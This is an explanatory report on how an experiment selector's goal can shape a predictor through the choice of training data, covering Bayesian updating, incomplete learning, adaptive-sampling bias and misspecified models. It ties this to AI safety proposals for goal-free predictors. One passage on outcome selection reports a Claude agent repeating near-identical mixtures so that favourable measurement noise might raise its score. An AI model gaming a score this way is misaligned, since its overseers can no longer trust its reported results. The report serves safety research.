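# How an Experiment Selector's Goals Reach a Predictor Through Its Training Data

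## The loop of prediction, experiment choice and retraining

Some automated laboratories use two pieces of software, a predictor and a selector. The predictor is a model that gives probabilities for the outcome of an experiment. The selector uses these probabilities to decide which experiment to run next. After a robot or a person runs the experiment, the laboratory adds the result to its record and retrains the predictor on the longer record. Then the cycle, called the retraining loop in this report, starts again.

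The selector chooses experiments to meet an objective, such as a high yield or as much information as possible from each experiment. The predictor is trained only to give high probability to what the instruments recorded. But the selector's objective determines which experiments are run, and therefore what data the predictor learns from. How much of the objective can reach the predictor this way?

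Some AI safety researchers hold that a world model, a system that predicts how the world responds to events and actions, would be safer if it were trained apart from any goal than if it were trained for planning. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising for downstream outcomes during training can produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Their design, Scientist AI, therefore keeps such outcomes out of the predictor's training signal. But a scientific predictor still needs new data, and something has to choose the experiments. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a research cycle in which the system helps to pick informative experiments and the results enlarge its dataset. If a goal could reach the predictor through the choice of data,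 keeping it out of the training signal would not be enough to keep the predictor free of it.

### One turn in a laboratory

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a very simple version of this loop. Their robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, always to a total of 250 microlitres, and a plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The task is to match a target set of absorbances. Here, x is the mixture and y is the set of three readings.

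In half of the campaigns, the predictor consists of three Gaussian processes, one for each wavelength. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a predicted value and a margin of uncertainty for any untried input. A campaign starts with 12 random mixtures, followed by 36 turns of prediction, selection and retraining. In each turn, the Gaussian processes forecast the readings, p(y|x), for any mixture x. The selector compares these forecasts with the target and picks the mixture with the largest expected improvement on the best match so far. The robot makes the mixture and the reader returns y, which takes about four and a half minutes. The laboratory then adds the new pair (x, y) to the record and refits the three models.

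The target enters only one of these steps. The Gaussian processes model absorbance, and a given well's reading at 600 nanometres is the same whatever the target colour. But three campaigns with the same set-up and different targets produced very different plates. The later wells were nearly all yellow in one campaign, green and olive in another, and almost uniformly red in the third. The plates show that the target affected the data. Qin and colleagues measured how close each campaign came to its target but did not compare the fitted models, so the target's effect on the predictor remains unknown.

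Some laboratories do not separate the quantity they predict from the goal of the search. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the family of methods to which this selector belongs, gives the example of an antibody search in which the Gaussian process models binding strength, which the search is also meant to maximise. If a laboratory changed its goal there, y would change too, and the predictor would differ simply because it had learned a different quantity. To test whether the goal affects the predictor through the choice of experiments, y has to be the same raw measurement under every goal.

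An experiment selector can have an objective other than reaching a target. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes Bayesian optimisation, which mainly seeks an optimum, from active learning, which selects the experiments for which the current model's predictions are least certain.

### The loop in four lines

Let θ stand for the predictor's parameters, D for the record and U for the selection objective.

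```
repeat:
  1.  x ← the experiment with the highest U(x; p_θ)       (select)
  2.  y ← the result of running x                         (nature)
  3.  D ← D with (x, y) added                             (record)
  4.  θ ← the θ that maximises Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i) over D   (refit)
```

U(x; p_θ) is the score that the selector gives to experiment x using the predictor's forecasts. It could be the expected yield if the laboratory wants yield, or the expected drop in uncertainty if it wants information. Line 1 can also use a planner that looks many experiments ahead.

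Line 4 is likelihood training. The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the outcomes actually observed, and training looks for the parameters that make this probability as high as possible. Taking logarithms turns a long product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss, a quantity to make small:

```
loss(θ)      =  − Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)
gradient(θ)  =  − Σ ∇_θ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)
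```

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Each number is how steeply the loss changes as its parameter changes. Training a large model means computing the gradient and changing every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many times over.

Suppose a recipe has worked in 7 runs out of 10 and the predictor has a single parameter θ, its probability of success. The likelihood is θ⁷(1−θ)³, and the slope of its logarithm is 7/θ − 3/(1−θ). At θ = 0.5 the slope is 8, so training raises θ. At θ = 0.7 it is zero and training stops. A laboratory that hopes the recipe will work and a rival that hopes it will fail get the same slope from the same ten runs. Neither hope has anywhere to go in the formula. (For a Gaussian process, part of line 4 is a calculation by Bayes' rule, but the objective is missing from that calculation too.)

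Line 4 treats the x's as fixed numbers, although earlier versions of the predictor helped to pick them. A programmer could instead differentiate through the whole loop to compute how a small change in θ would alter the later experiments and their scores. That derivative, which line 4 does not compute, would contain U.

U controls which terms the sum contains. Over a long record, the loss per experiment approaches an average of the prediction error, weighted by q_U(x), the share of the record that experiment x takes up when the selector pursues U. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field in which software learns to act from rewards, describes a two-player game with the same structure. The policy player maximises reward inside the learned model. The model player minimises its prediction error, averaged over the situations that the policy visits in the real world. The model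 player's loss contains no reward term, but it depends on the policy because the policy determines which situations are averaged.

The safety proposal relies on this separation, but people who build planning systems tend to see it as a defect. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes essentially the same loop as the field's basic algorithm: collect data, update the model, update the policy. It reviews 46 papers on removing the separation, since a model trained only for accuracy may use its capacity on details that don't affect decisions.

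### Policies and policy iteration

The selector is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The situation is the record so far, together with the predictor fitted to it, and the action is the next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) likewise treats acquisition functions, the formulas that score candidate experiments, as decision rules for the laboratory.

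Policy iteration is a classic method for finding the best policy, and it alternates between two steps. The first is evaluation. Take the current policy and work out its value V(s) in each situation s, meaning the total reward to expect from s onwards if one keeps following the policy, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ at each step. The second is improvement. Build a new policy that in each situation s takes the action a with the highest

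```
R(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the situation that a leads to)
```

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. Think of a chemist who always heats to 60 degrees. She works out what this habit earns in the long run from each starting mixture. Then she asks, mixture by mixture, whether some other first move, followed by the old habit, would earn more. Where it would, she switches, and then she evaluates the new habit. As *Reinforcement Learning* shows, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every situation, and with finitely many situations and actions the process reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

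The retraining loop looks a lot like this. Line 4 makes an estimate, line 1 picks whatever is best by that estimate, and the pick changes the data used for the next estimate. The vocabulary also overlaps, since *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces policy evaluation as "the prediction problem". One difference is that reward is part of the definition of V, so changing the goal changes the value function even when the world stays the same, whereas the probability of a reading given a mixture is defined without reward. How similar the two loops are depends on what the predictor has to predict.

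### Three things a predictor may learn

In the simplest case, the predictor learns only the distribution of outcomes given experiments, p(y|x). For example, it might predict how much light a dye mixture will absorb at 600 nanometres. The correct answer depends on the dyes and the plate reader, so it is the same whatever the selector's goal U is.

A predictor may also forecast results that depend on what the selector does later. For example, after the first few mixtures, it may forecast whether the campaign will match its target by the 48th. The answer depends on the chemistry and on which mixtures the selector chooses next. In the dye laboratory, the Bayesian optimiser failed to match the third target in 48 mixtures, while an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5 matched it at the 11th, using the same robot. The correct forecast was therefore "no" for the optimiser and "yes" for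 the agent. The correct forecast can also change with U, so a predictor that learns to make such forecasts well has learned something about U.

The predictor may instead learn which experiments get chosen, that is, the probability of experiment x given the record so far. This happens whenever the model is trained to predict every entry in the laboratory log, choices as well as readings. A model that accurately predicts the selector's next choice can also generate that choice, so it could replace the selector. *Reinforcement Learning* describes BetaZero, a planning system that trains on choices and later results together. BetaZero searches ahead from its current beliefs, then stores those beliefs, the search's preferences among actions and the rewards that followed. It uses these data to train the network that guides the next search.

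These cases need separate treatment. A proof about a predictor of absorbances does not carry over to a predictor of campaigns or of choices.

### Which results stay in the record

Line 3 of the loop adds every result, good or bad, so the loop uses input selection, which means choosing which experiments to run and keeping all the results. Outcome selection would mean keeping or dropping records according to how the experiment turned out.

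Input selection allows the selector to study every earlier result before it chooses an experiment, but not the result of that experiment, which does not exist yet. If the earlier recipe has a true success rate of 70 percent, a laboratory that likes it and runs it 1,000 times instead of 10 will see about 700 successes. The predictor's estimate will stay near 0.7, with less uncertainty.

Now let the laboratory throw away two of every three failures. About 700 successes and 100 failures remain, and the same likelihood training on the same architecture gives 700/800, or 0.875. In general, if P(y|x) is the true probability of an outcome and k(x, y) is the chance that its record survives, the predictor learns from data in which outcome y has the probability

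```
P(y | x) · k(x, y)  /  Σ_y' P(y' | x) · k(x, y')
```

When k depends only on x, it cancels and leaves P(y|x). If k depends on y, it doesn't cancel, so the laboratory's preference for successful results changes the quantity that the predictor estimates, even though the loss is the same.

Outcome selection, taken far enough, turns plain fitting into an optimiser. The cross-entropy method, also described in *Reinforcement Learning*, draws candidate actions from a bell curve, scores them all, keeps the best few, refits the curve to those and repeats. The refitting step doesn't use the scores, but the curve moves towards high-scoring actions over the rounds because the lower-scoring ones are discarded before each refit.

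A laboratory can move from one kind of selection to the other almost without noticing. Late in its campaigns, the Claude agent repeated nearly identical mixtures so that favourable measurement noise might improve its score. If the laboratory keeps all the repeats, the predictor learns how noisy the reader is, but if it keeps only the closest match, the predictor learns that the mixture is better than it is. A synthesis that clogs the instrument and leaves no reading is also missing from the data because of its outcome, though nobody planned to exclude it.

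### The question

Suppose two loops have the same world, architecture, starting parameters, loss and number of experiments, and both keep every result. One has the objective U and the other a different objective, U′. After the last refit, their predictors are θ_U and θ_U′. Any two runs differ by chance, so the comparison has to be between averages over many runs. The questions are whether changing the objective changes the trained predictor, and whether it does so in a way that serves U.

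After a short run, a model fitted mostly to yellow wells and one fitted mostly to red wells will almost certainly differ, at least in the uncertainty of their predictions about red, because they were fitted to different data. It is harder to say whether the difference fades as the record grows. That depends on whether the model class contains the true relation between mixture and reading.

To measure the second part, let J_U(θ) be the real-world score, under U, of a selector that pursues U and consults predictor θ. The loop has served U if J_U(θ_U) is higher than J_U(θ_U′). This can be harmless, since a predictor trained mostly on yellow mixtures may simply be more accurate about yellow, which would help anyone who wants yellow. It would be more worrying if the predictor gave false probabilities that favoured outcomes that score highly under U, even to a person with an unrelated question.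 Both effects would raise J_U, but in a predictor of outcomes alone, only the biased errors would resemble a goal.

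## What an exact Bayesian predictor learns from chosen experiments

An exact Bayesian predictor starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis in its model class before any data arrive. After each result, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that result under the hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. This calculation is infeasible for a large neural network, but the exact case is still a useful starting point because a short proof shows that the selector's reasons for choosing an experiment don't affect how the predictor updates on the result.

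### The selector's rule cancels

Write π(θ) for the prior probability of hypothesis θ, and D_i for the record after i experiments. The selector chooses experiment x_i with probability q(x_i | D_{i−1}), which may depend on the earlier record in any way at all. It may chase yield or uncertainty, or amount to tossing a coin. The world then returns y_i with probability p(y_i | x_i, θ). If θ is true, the probability of the whole record is

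```
P(D_n | θ)  =  Π q(x_i | D_{i−1})  ·  Π p(y_i | x_i, θ)
```

The first product doesn't contain θ, because the selector has only the record to go on. (It also uses the predictor's forecasts, but those are a function of the record too.) Bayes' rule puts this product both above and below the line:

```
                 π(θ) · Πq · Πp(y_i | x_i, θ)             π(θ) · Πp(y_i | x_i, θ)
P(θ | D_n)  =  -----------------------------------  =  ------------------------------
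               Σ_θ' π(θ') · Πq · Πp(y_i | x_i, θ')     Σ_θ' π(θ') · Πp(y_i | x_i, θ')
```

The selection objective U appears only in q, so it drops out of the posterior when q does. Two laboratories with opposite goals but the same record therefore end up with the same posterior.

Research on pricing uses the same fact. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, model a seller who does not know which of two demand curves is true. The seller updates on the price offered and whether the customer bought. The update rule has no term for why the seller chose that price, and it is the same for every pricing policy.

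The general result comes from *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which gives two conditions under which a Bayesian can ignore the process that made values go missing. Here, the missing values are the outcomes of experiments that nobody ran. The values must be "missing at random", which means that whether a value is missing depends only on observed values. The parameters of the process must also be "distinct" from θ, so that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. A selector that works only from the record meets both conditions.

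### Four ways the argument fails

To learn the right success rate, the predictor needs a record of the reason for each choice. Suppose a recipe succeeds 90 percent of the time with fresh reagent and 30 percent with stale, half the bottles are stale, and the log has no column for freshness. A technician who wants successes sniffs each bottle and runs the recipe only with fresh reagent, so the predictor learns a success rate near 0.9. Another technician, who is looking for failures, uses only stale reagent, and the predictor learns a rate near 0.3. The correct rate for a bottle taken at random is 0.6. Each predictor's error is in the direction of the result its technician was looking for, even though both technicians kept every result and neither changed the loss. Adding a freshness column to the log would correct both errors.

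A milder version violates Rubin's second condition. If a chemist picks a recipe because it worked well at her previous job and doesn't write this down, her choice is evidence about θ. A predictor that ignores q loses that evidence, although the runs themselves won't mislead it.

The argument also fails under outcome selection, because the survival chance k(x, y) doesn't cancel. Suppose a laboratory makes three attempts at a recipe that works 30 percent of the time and logs only the best one. The entry is a success unless all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. A predictor trained without a record of this selection learns a success rate of about 0.66. If the log includes a note that each entry is the best of three, an exact Bayesian predictor can use 1 − (1−θ)³ as the probability of a successful entry, where θ is the recipe's success rate, and recover 0.3.

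The model class also has to contain the true relation. A straight line fitted to the curve y = x² has a slope near 0 if the selector chooses points close to x = 0, and near 2 if it chooses points close to x = 1. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derives three criteria for picking the most informative measurement. MacKay acknowledges that all three assume a correct hypothesis space and that this may be their main weakness.

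Finally, the predictor has to apply Bayes' rule exactly. Under Bayes' rule, the same ten results give the same posterior in any order. But order matters for a predictor that starts at 0.5 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Seven successes followed by three failures leave it at 0.55, while three failures followed by seven successes leave it at 0.70. (With a uniform prior, the exact answer is 0.67 both times.) The selector can't pick the results, but it decides which experiments come last, and a network trained briefly on each new batch may give the last experiments too much weight.

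### An option that gets one chance

All of this concerns what the predictor concludes from a given record. The objective still decides which record it gets.

Suppose a laboratory knows that recipe A succeeds 45 percent of the time. Nobody has tried recipe B, and the predictor's prior for B's success rate is uniform from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures of B, the predictor's probability that the next trial of B succeeds is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

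A selector whose goal is a success on the next run tries B first, because B's forecast of 0.50 exceeds A's 0.45. If B fails, its forecast drops to 1/3 and the selector goes back to A. Further runs of A carry no information about B, so B's forecast stays at 1/3 permanently. If B's true rate is 0.8, the selector abandons B after the first trial with probability 0.2. It can also abandon B later, since one success followed by two failures gives a forecast of 2/5, which is also below 0.45. In total, it abandons B in just under 25 percent of campaigns. A selector whose goal is information has no reason to run A, so it keeps testing B. After 100 trials with 80 successes, its forecast for B is 81/102, or 0.79.

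The predictor whose estimate for B stays at 1/3 has calculated it correctly. Among many recipes with success rates drawn uniformly, those that fail their first trial have an average rate of 1/3. The predictor's 95 percent interval for B runs from 0.01 to 0.84, so anyone who looks at the whole posterior can see that B's rate is still very uncertain.

So changing the objective can permanently change the trained predictor, even with exact inference and a complete record. Averaged over many campaigns with a true rate of 0.8, the long-run forecast for B is about 0.69 under the first selector and 0.80 under the second. The first selector, whose objective is immediate success, would do better with the other laboratory's predictor. It would then choose B and succeed at a rate of 0.80. With its own predictor it averages about 0.71, because it is stuck on A about a quarter of the time. In the notation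 of the two loops, J_U(θ_U) is lower than J_U(θ_U′).

The lasting errors do tend to go in one direction, though. If the predictor overestimates B, the selector runs B and the results correct the estimate. If it underestimates B, the selector doesn't run B, so the error remains. A selector that seeks success therefore tends to leave a predictor too pessimistic about neglected options, and one that seeks failures would leave it too optimistic.

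### Does patience help?

The first selector looked only one run ahead, but a selector that plans for the long term may also fail to test B enough to learn the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who can choose from a finite set of prices and follows the best possible plan, counting future profits somewhat less than present ones. (A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines with unknown odds.) This seller has some chance of settling on the wrong price forever, which Rothschild called incomplete learning. A trial sacrifices some expected profit now, while its benefit comes later and is discounted, so after enough bad luck the expected benefit no longer justifies another trial.

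Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, simulated how patience affects a player's choice between a familiar option, equivalent to a 50 percent success rate, and a new one that is better than the player expects. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the player never tried the new option. With a factor of 0.9, the result depended on the prior. When the player expected a 40 percent success rate and the true rate was 95 percent, the new option made up 96.5 percent of the player's choices, weighted by the discount factor. When the player expected 25 percent and the true rate was 75 percent, the player never chose it.

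In these examples a trial of one option gives no information about the other. Learning can be much easier if the options share a parameter. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, by Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, considers options whose expected rewards are linear functions of one unknown number. A selector that always takes the option with the best current estimate eventually settles on the best one in that setting. Laboratory predictors also share parameters across recipes, so trials of other recipes probably give some information about an untried one, unlike in the case of B.

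Sharing doesn't help if the hypotheses give the same probabilities for the chosen experiment's results. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The two lines cross at p = 1, where both give 50 percent. If a seller gives the second line a probability of 2/3, the expected chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5p, and the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer is 1. Whether or not that customer buys, the seller's belief stays at 2/3 and the price stays at 1. Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's beliefs converge under every pricing policy, though not always to the truth. If the seller always chooses prices at which the two predicted chances of a sale differ by at least a fixed amount, the beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast.

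The problem remains when a single best estimate replaces the posterior. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, analysed a decision maker who refits a model by least squares after every observation and then acts as if the estimate were certain. With Gaussian noise, least squares is the same as maximum-likelihood training, so this procedure is close to the retraining loop. The estimate has a positive probability of converging to a wrong value, even though the model class is correct and the record is complete. The usual remedy is to make the decision maker run some experiments it would not choose based on its current estimate.

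### False beliefs that no experiment contradicts

Game theory has a general description of such traps. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which every player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Players' beliefs about moves that nobody makes may be false, since no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

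Fudenberg and Levine's later paper gives the example of a government that believes low inflation would cause high unemployment. It keeps inflation high, and unemployment is low. In the model, unemployment would also be low with low inflation, and the government would be better off, but it never tries low inflation and so never finds out. If it had instead wrongly believed that a harmful policy was good, it would have tried the policy, seen the results and eventually dropped it.

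A little experimenting may not be enough to correct a mistaken belief. In another of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor invests only in the other. An economist studying these episodes concludes that a country without a monopoly gets no investment. Yet if both refused, the investor would invest in both, and welfare per country would be 4 instead of about 3.3. A laboratory that changes one ingredient at a time could make the same mistake if two changes are each harmful alone but an improvement together.

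Such a belief can persist even in a reasoner with unlimited computing power. AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some priors nevertheless stop AIXI from ever testing a false belief.

They start from an ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ, and an arbitrary computable policy π, which may be a very bad one. Then they add an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives every observation the same probability as ξ does. If the agent departs from π even once, ν pays a reward of zero for ever. The new prior, called dogmatic, is

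```
ξ′  =  ½ ν  +  (ε/2) ξ          (ε is a small positive number)
```

While the agent follows π, its observations are equally likely under ν and ξ, so its belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent stays 99 percent sure that any deviation will leave it with no further reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most it can expect from deviating is ε/(1 + ε). If it expects more than ε from following π, it keeps following π.

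Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, the agent keeps following π and averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random. Its forecast of its own future reward still converges to the true value, and only its beliefs about actions it never takes remain wrong.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves say they should be regarded as unnatural. But the prior and the objective play the same separate roles in the laboratory. The false belief came from the prior, and the pursuit of reward only kept the agent from testing it. Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. But exploration is risky when the feared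 outcome is serious. Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent that is guaranteed to succeed eventually has to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Why the averages come out low

Suppose someone ignores the predictor and averages the recorded results for each option. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, for a broad class of selectors, this average is too low in expectation for every option, including the best. The only exception is an option whose number of trials doesn't depend on its own results.

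The proof needs two properties of the selector. First, a better average for an option, other things equal, must never make the selector less likely to choose it. Second, if the selector does not choose an option, that option's exact results must not affect which of the others it chooses. Common methods satisfy both, including greedy choice and upper-confidence-bound rules, which add a bonus for options with few trials.

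A small case shows where the bias comes from. Two recipes each succeed half the time. The laboratory runs each once, then gives a third run to the one with the better result, or to recipe 1 if they tie. If recipe 1 succeeds at first (probability 1/2), it always gets the third run, and its average will be 0.75 in expectation. If both recipes fail (probability 1/4), recipe 1 also gets the third run, and its expected average is 0.25. If recipe 1 fails and recipe 2 succeeds (probability 1/4), recipe 1 gets no second chance and its average stays at 0. Altogether

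```
½ · 0.75  +  ¼ · 0.25  +  ¼ · 0   =   0.4375
```

although the true rate is 0.5. A lucky start leads to more trials, which pull the average back towards the truth, whereas after an unlucky start the average can stay where it is.

The posterior uses the same results and is still correct, by the cancellation argument. The two findings are compatible because Nie and colleagues average over all the records that might arise at a fixed true rate, whereas Bayes' rule averages over the rates that might be true given a fixed record. If the rates of both recipes come from a uniform prior, the posterior mean for recipe 1 averages exactly 0.5, the prior mean, over all worlds and records, while the raw average comes to 0.458. With the true rate fixed, the posterior mean can also be too low on average, as it was for recipe B, where it came to 0.69 instead of 0.80. Rubin made the same distinction in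 1976. Statements about how an estimate varies over repeated sampling also require that the observed data are "observed at random", and a selector that reacts to results violates this condition.

The bias matters for the retraining loop because likelihood training, with a separate success rate for each recipe, returns exactly the raw average. If the selector favours success, the predictor then underestimates every recipe a little, so the selector's objective affects the predictor's estimates without any gradient. The size of the remaining bias depends on the selector. Nie and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 500 rounds with three options. Under an upper-confidence-bound rule, the bias for the best option soon shrank to about zero because the rule kept sampling it. Under greedy choice, it levelled off below zero because greedy choice sometimes abandons the best option permanently. The inferior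 options could stay underestimated under both rules.

The bias can also be positive. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) examines what happens when the results also determine when to stop or which option to report. If a laboratory ends a campaign as soon as a recipe's average crosses a target, that average is too high in expectation. If it reports whichever recipe looks best at the end, the reported average is also too high in expectation. A laboratory that does all of this has biases in both directions, and the net effect depends on the details. The exact posterior needs no adjustment for the stopping rule, as long as the decision to stop depended only on the record.

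## How the choice of inputs changes a predictor that cannot fit everything

An exact Bayesian predictor learns correctly from a complete record partly because one of its hypotheses is true. Many predictors used in practice are misspecified, meaning that none of their hypotheses is true. A chemist may fit a straight line to a response that curves, or a network may be too small to store everything in the record. A misspecified predictor has to be wrong about some experiments. Which ones it gets wrong depends on how often each experiment appears in the training data, which the selector controls.

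### The errors that training tolerates

Suppose for now that the selector draws its experiments from a fixed distribution q(x) and doesn't react to results. As the record grows, the average loss per experiment approaches

```
L(θ)  =  − Σ_x q(x) Σ_y P(y|x) log p_θ(y|x)
```

where P(y|x) is the true probability of outcome y. Adding and subtracting log P(y|x) splits this into two sums:

```
L(θ)  =  Σ_x q(x) · H(x)   +   Σ_x q(x) · KL( P(y|x) || p_θ(y|x) )
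```

H(x) is the randomness of the outcome itself, which doesn't depend on θ, so training can't reduce it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y P(y|x) log [P(y|x) / p_θ(y|x)], which is zero when the forecast equals the truth and positive otherwise. Likelihood training therefore ends at the parameters with the smallest average divergence, weighted by q. An error about experiment x adds q(x) times its divergence to this average, so it adds nothing if the selector never runs x.

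White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the standard reference for this limit, shows that likelihood training still converges when no parameter setting is correct, but that the usual significance tests become invalid. The margin of error calculated for a misspecified predictor can therefore also be wrong.

### A straight line through a curve

Suppose again that the truth is y = x², now with a little random noise and x between −2 and 2. The predictor is a straight line with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, so likelihood training is least squares, which minimizes the squared error averaged over q.

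If the experiments are spread evenly over [1, 2], the mean of x is 3/2 and the mean of x² is 7/3. The covariance of x and x² is 1/4 and the variance of x is 1/12, so the slope is 3 and the intercept is 7/3 − 9/2 = −13/6. The same calculation for two other laboratories gives:

| Experiments spread evenly over | Fitted line | Forecast at x = 2 (truth: 4) | Forecast at x = −2 (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
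| [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 | 3.83 | −8.17 |
| [−2, −1] | −3x − 13/6 | −8.17 | 3.83 |
| [−2, 2] | 4/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The three laboratories study the same world, use the same model class and loss, and keep every result. More data would not bring their lines closer together.

The error bars don't show the problem either. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each laboratory estimates the noise level from its data when it fits the line. The laboratory that works on [1, 2] gets an estimate of about 0.125, because the line fits well there. At x = −2 its forecast is wrong by almost 100 times that estimate. The laboratory that samples the whole range gets an estimate of about 1.2, so its largest error is only a little over twice its estimate.

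A line can serve the objective that chose its data. Suppose a laboratory needs a reading of 3 and its equipment only allows x between 1 and 2. Using the line fitted to data from [1, 2], it picks x = 1.72 and gets 2.97. Using the line fitted to data from [−2, −1], it sees only negative forecasts for the x values it can use. The one closest to 3 is at x = 1, where the laboratory gets a reading of 1. This laboratory therefore does much better with the predictor trained on its own choices. The reverse happened with recipe B, where the selector that wanted success would have done better with the other laboratory's predictor.

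This is specialisation, and it could be quite harmless. The line fitted on [1, 2] also predicts readings far below the truth on the left side, but the direction of that error depends on the shape of the curve. If the truth were −x² and the selector still worked on [1, 2], the fitted line would be far too high on the left. A laboratory that wants high readings would therefore get a predictor that underestimates the unexplored side with the first curve and overestimates it with the second. The laboratory's objective determines where the large errors occur, but whether they are too high or too low depends on the true curve and the model class.

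Exploration, which was the remedy for recipe B, has an awkward side effect in a misspecified predictor. Suppose the laboratory on [1, 2] takes 1 percent of its readings from [−2, −1]. The slope drops from 3 to 1.42, because distant points pull hard on a least-squares line. At 10 percent the slope is only 0.22. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the true response rises from 1 to 4, while the line now rises from 2.3 to 2.5. The exploring laboratory no longer has absurd forecasts for the left side, but it has lost most of its accuracy on the side where it works. (These are all fixed distributions. If the selector uses the fitted line to decide where to go next, q itself moves.)

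### A predictor that contains the truth

Suppose the model class contains a θ* for which p_θ* equals P at every x. Then each divergence is zero at θ*. Divergences can't be negative, so θ* minimises the weighted average for any q. Tian (2024, *Lecture 3*) gives this argument for why ordinary likelihood training adapts to a change of inputs without correction.

The selector still has to cover enough inputs that no other θ gives the same forecasts on all of them. For a quadratic predictor, a + bx + cx², three different values of x are enough to rule out every other quadratic. A quadratic predictor therefore recovers y = x² in all three laboratories above, and its forecast at x = −2 is correct even when it is trained on data from the laboratory that never went below x = 1.

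It takes longer to get there, though. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, bounded the error for a finite record of n experiments. (Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use, while P(y|x) stays the same.) Up to constants and a logarithm, the excess loss is

```
Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n
```

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information under the training inputs and under the inputs where the predictor will be used. Fisher information measures how precisely the outcomes determine the parameters. If the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, the trace equals the number of parameters, which is 3 for the quadratic. For training on [1, 2] and use on [−2, −1], the trace is about 15,200. The laboratory on the right therefore needs roughly 5,000 times as many experiments to forecast the left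 side as accurately as a laboratory that works there. With 1,000 readings and noise of 0.1, the quadratic's typical error on the left is about 0.4, while the straight line's is about 9 regardless of the number of readings.

Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on plain likelihood in this setting by more than a constant factor. If the model class is right, reweighting the data cannot make up for experiments the selector didn't choose.

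Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly the relevant one, because large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. That may be so, but the approximation has to hold on the inputs where predictions are needed. On [1, 2] the straight line's typical misfit is 0.075, which is less than the noise, so a chemist who tested it only on new mixtures from that range would probably call it approximately correct. Ge and colleagues' result is also limited to models with a fixed list of parameters, and they cite earlier work in which plain likelihood was provably suboptimal for a more flexible, nonparametric class.

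For misspecified predictors the classic correction is a weight. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, multiplied each term of the log-likelihood by the ratio

```
w(x)  =  (density of x where the predictor will be used) / (density of x in the record)
```

and showed that, with a large record, this is the best choice of weight when the model is wrong. When the model is right, equal weights are best. In between, with a moderate amount of data, the best weighting lies between the two.

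In the example with 1 percent of readings from the left, a weight of 99 on those readings gives the two sides equal influence and brings the slope to zero. But if all the readings come from [1, 2], weighting can't do this, because there are no readings on the left to weight.

### Information-seeking selectors have the same problem

A selector whose only goal is to learn can still distort the predictor. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) constructed a case in which a learner that requests labels only for points it is uncertain about settles on an inferior classifier, even with unlimited labels.

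The data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier is a threshold, with minus below it and plus above it:

```
group      1        2        3                     4
share     45%       5%       5%                   45%
label      −        +        half −, half +        +
```

The learner first labels a few random points. If it labels five, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that all of them come from the two outer groups. In that case, it puts its threshold about halfway between these groups, inside group 3, and labels the point nearest the threshold. That point is in group 3, and so is every later one. The threshold ends up exactly between the two halves of group 3 and misclassifies all of group 2, an error of 5 percent. A threshold just to the left of group 2 would misclassify only the minus half of group 3, an error of 2.5 percent.

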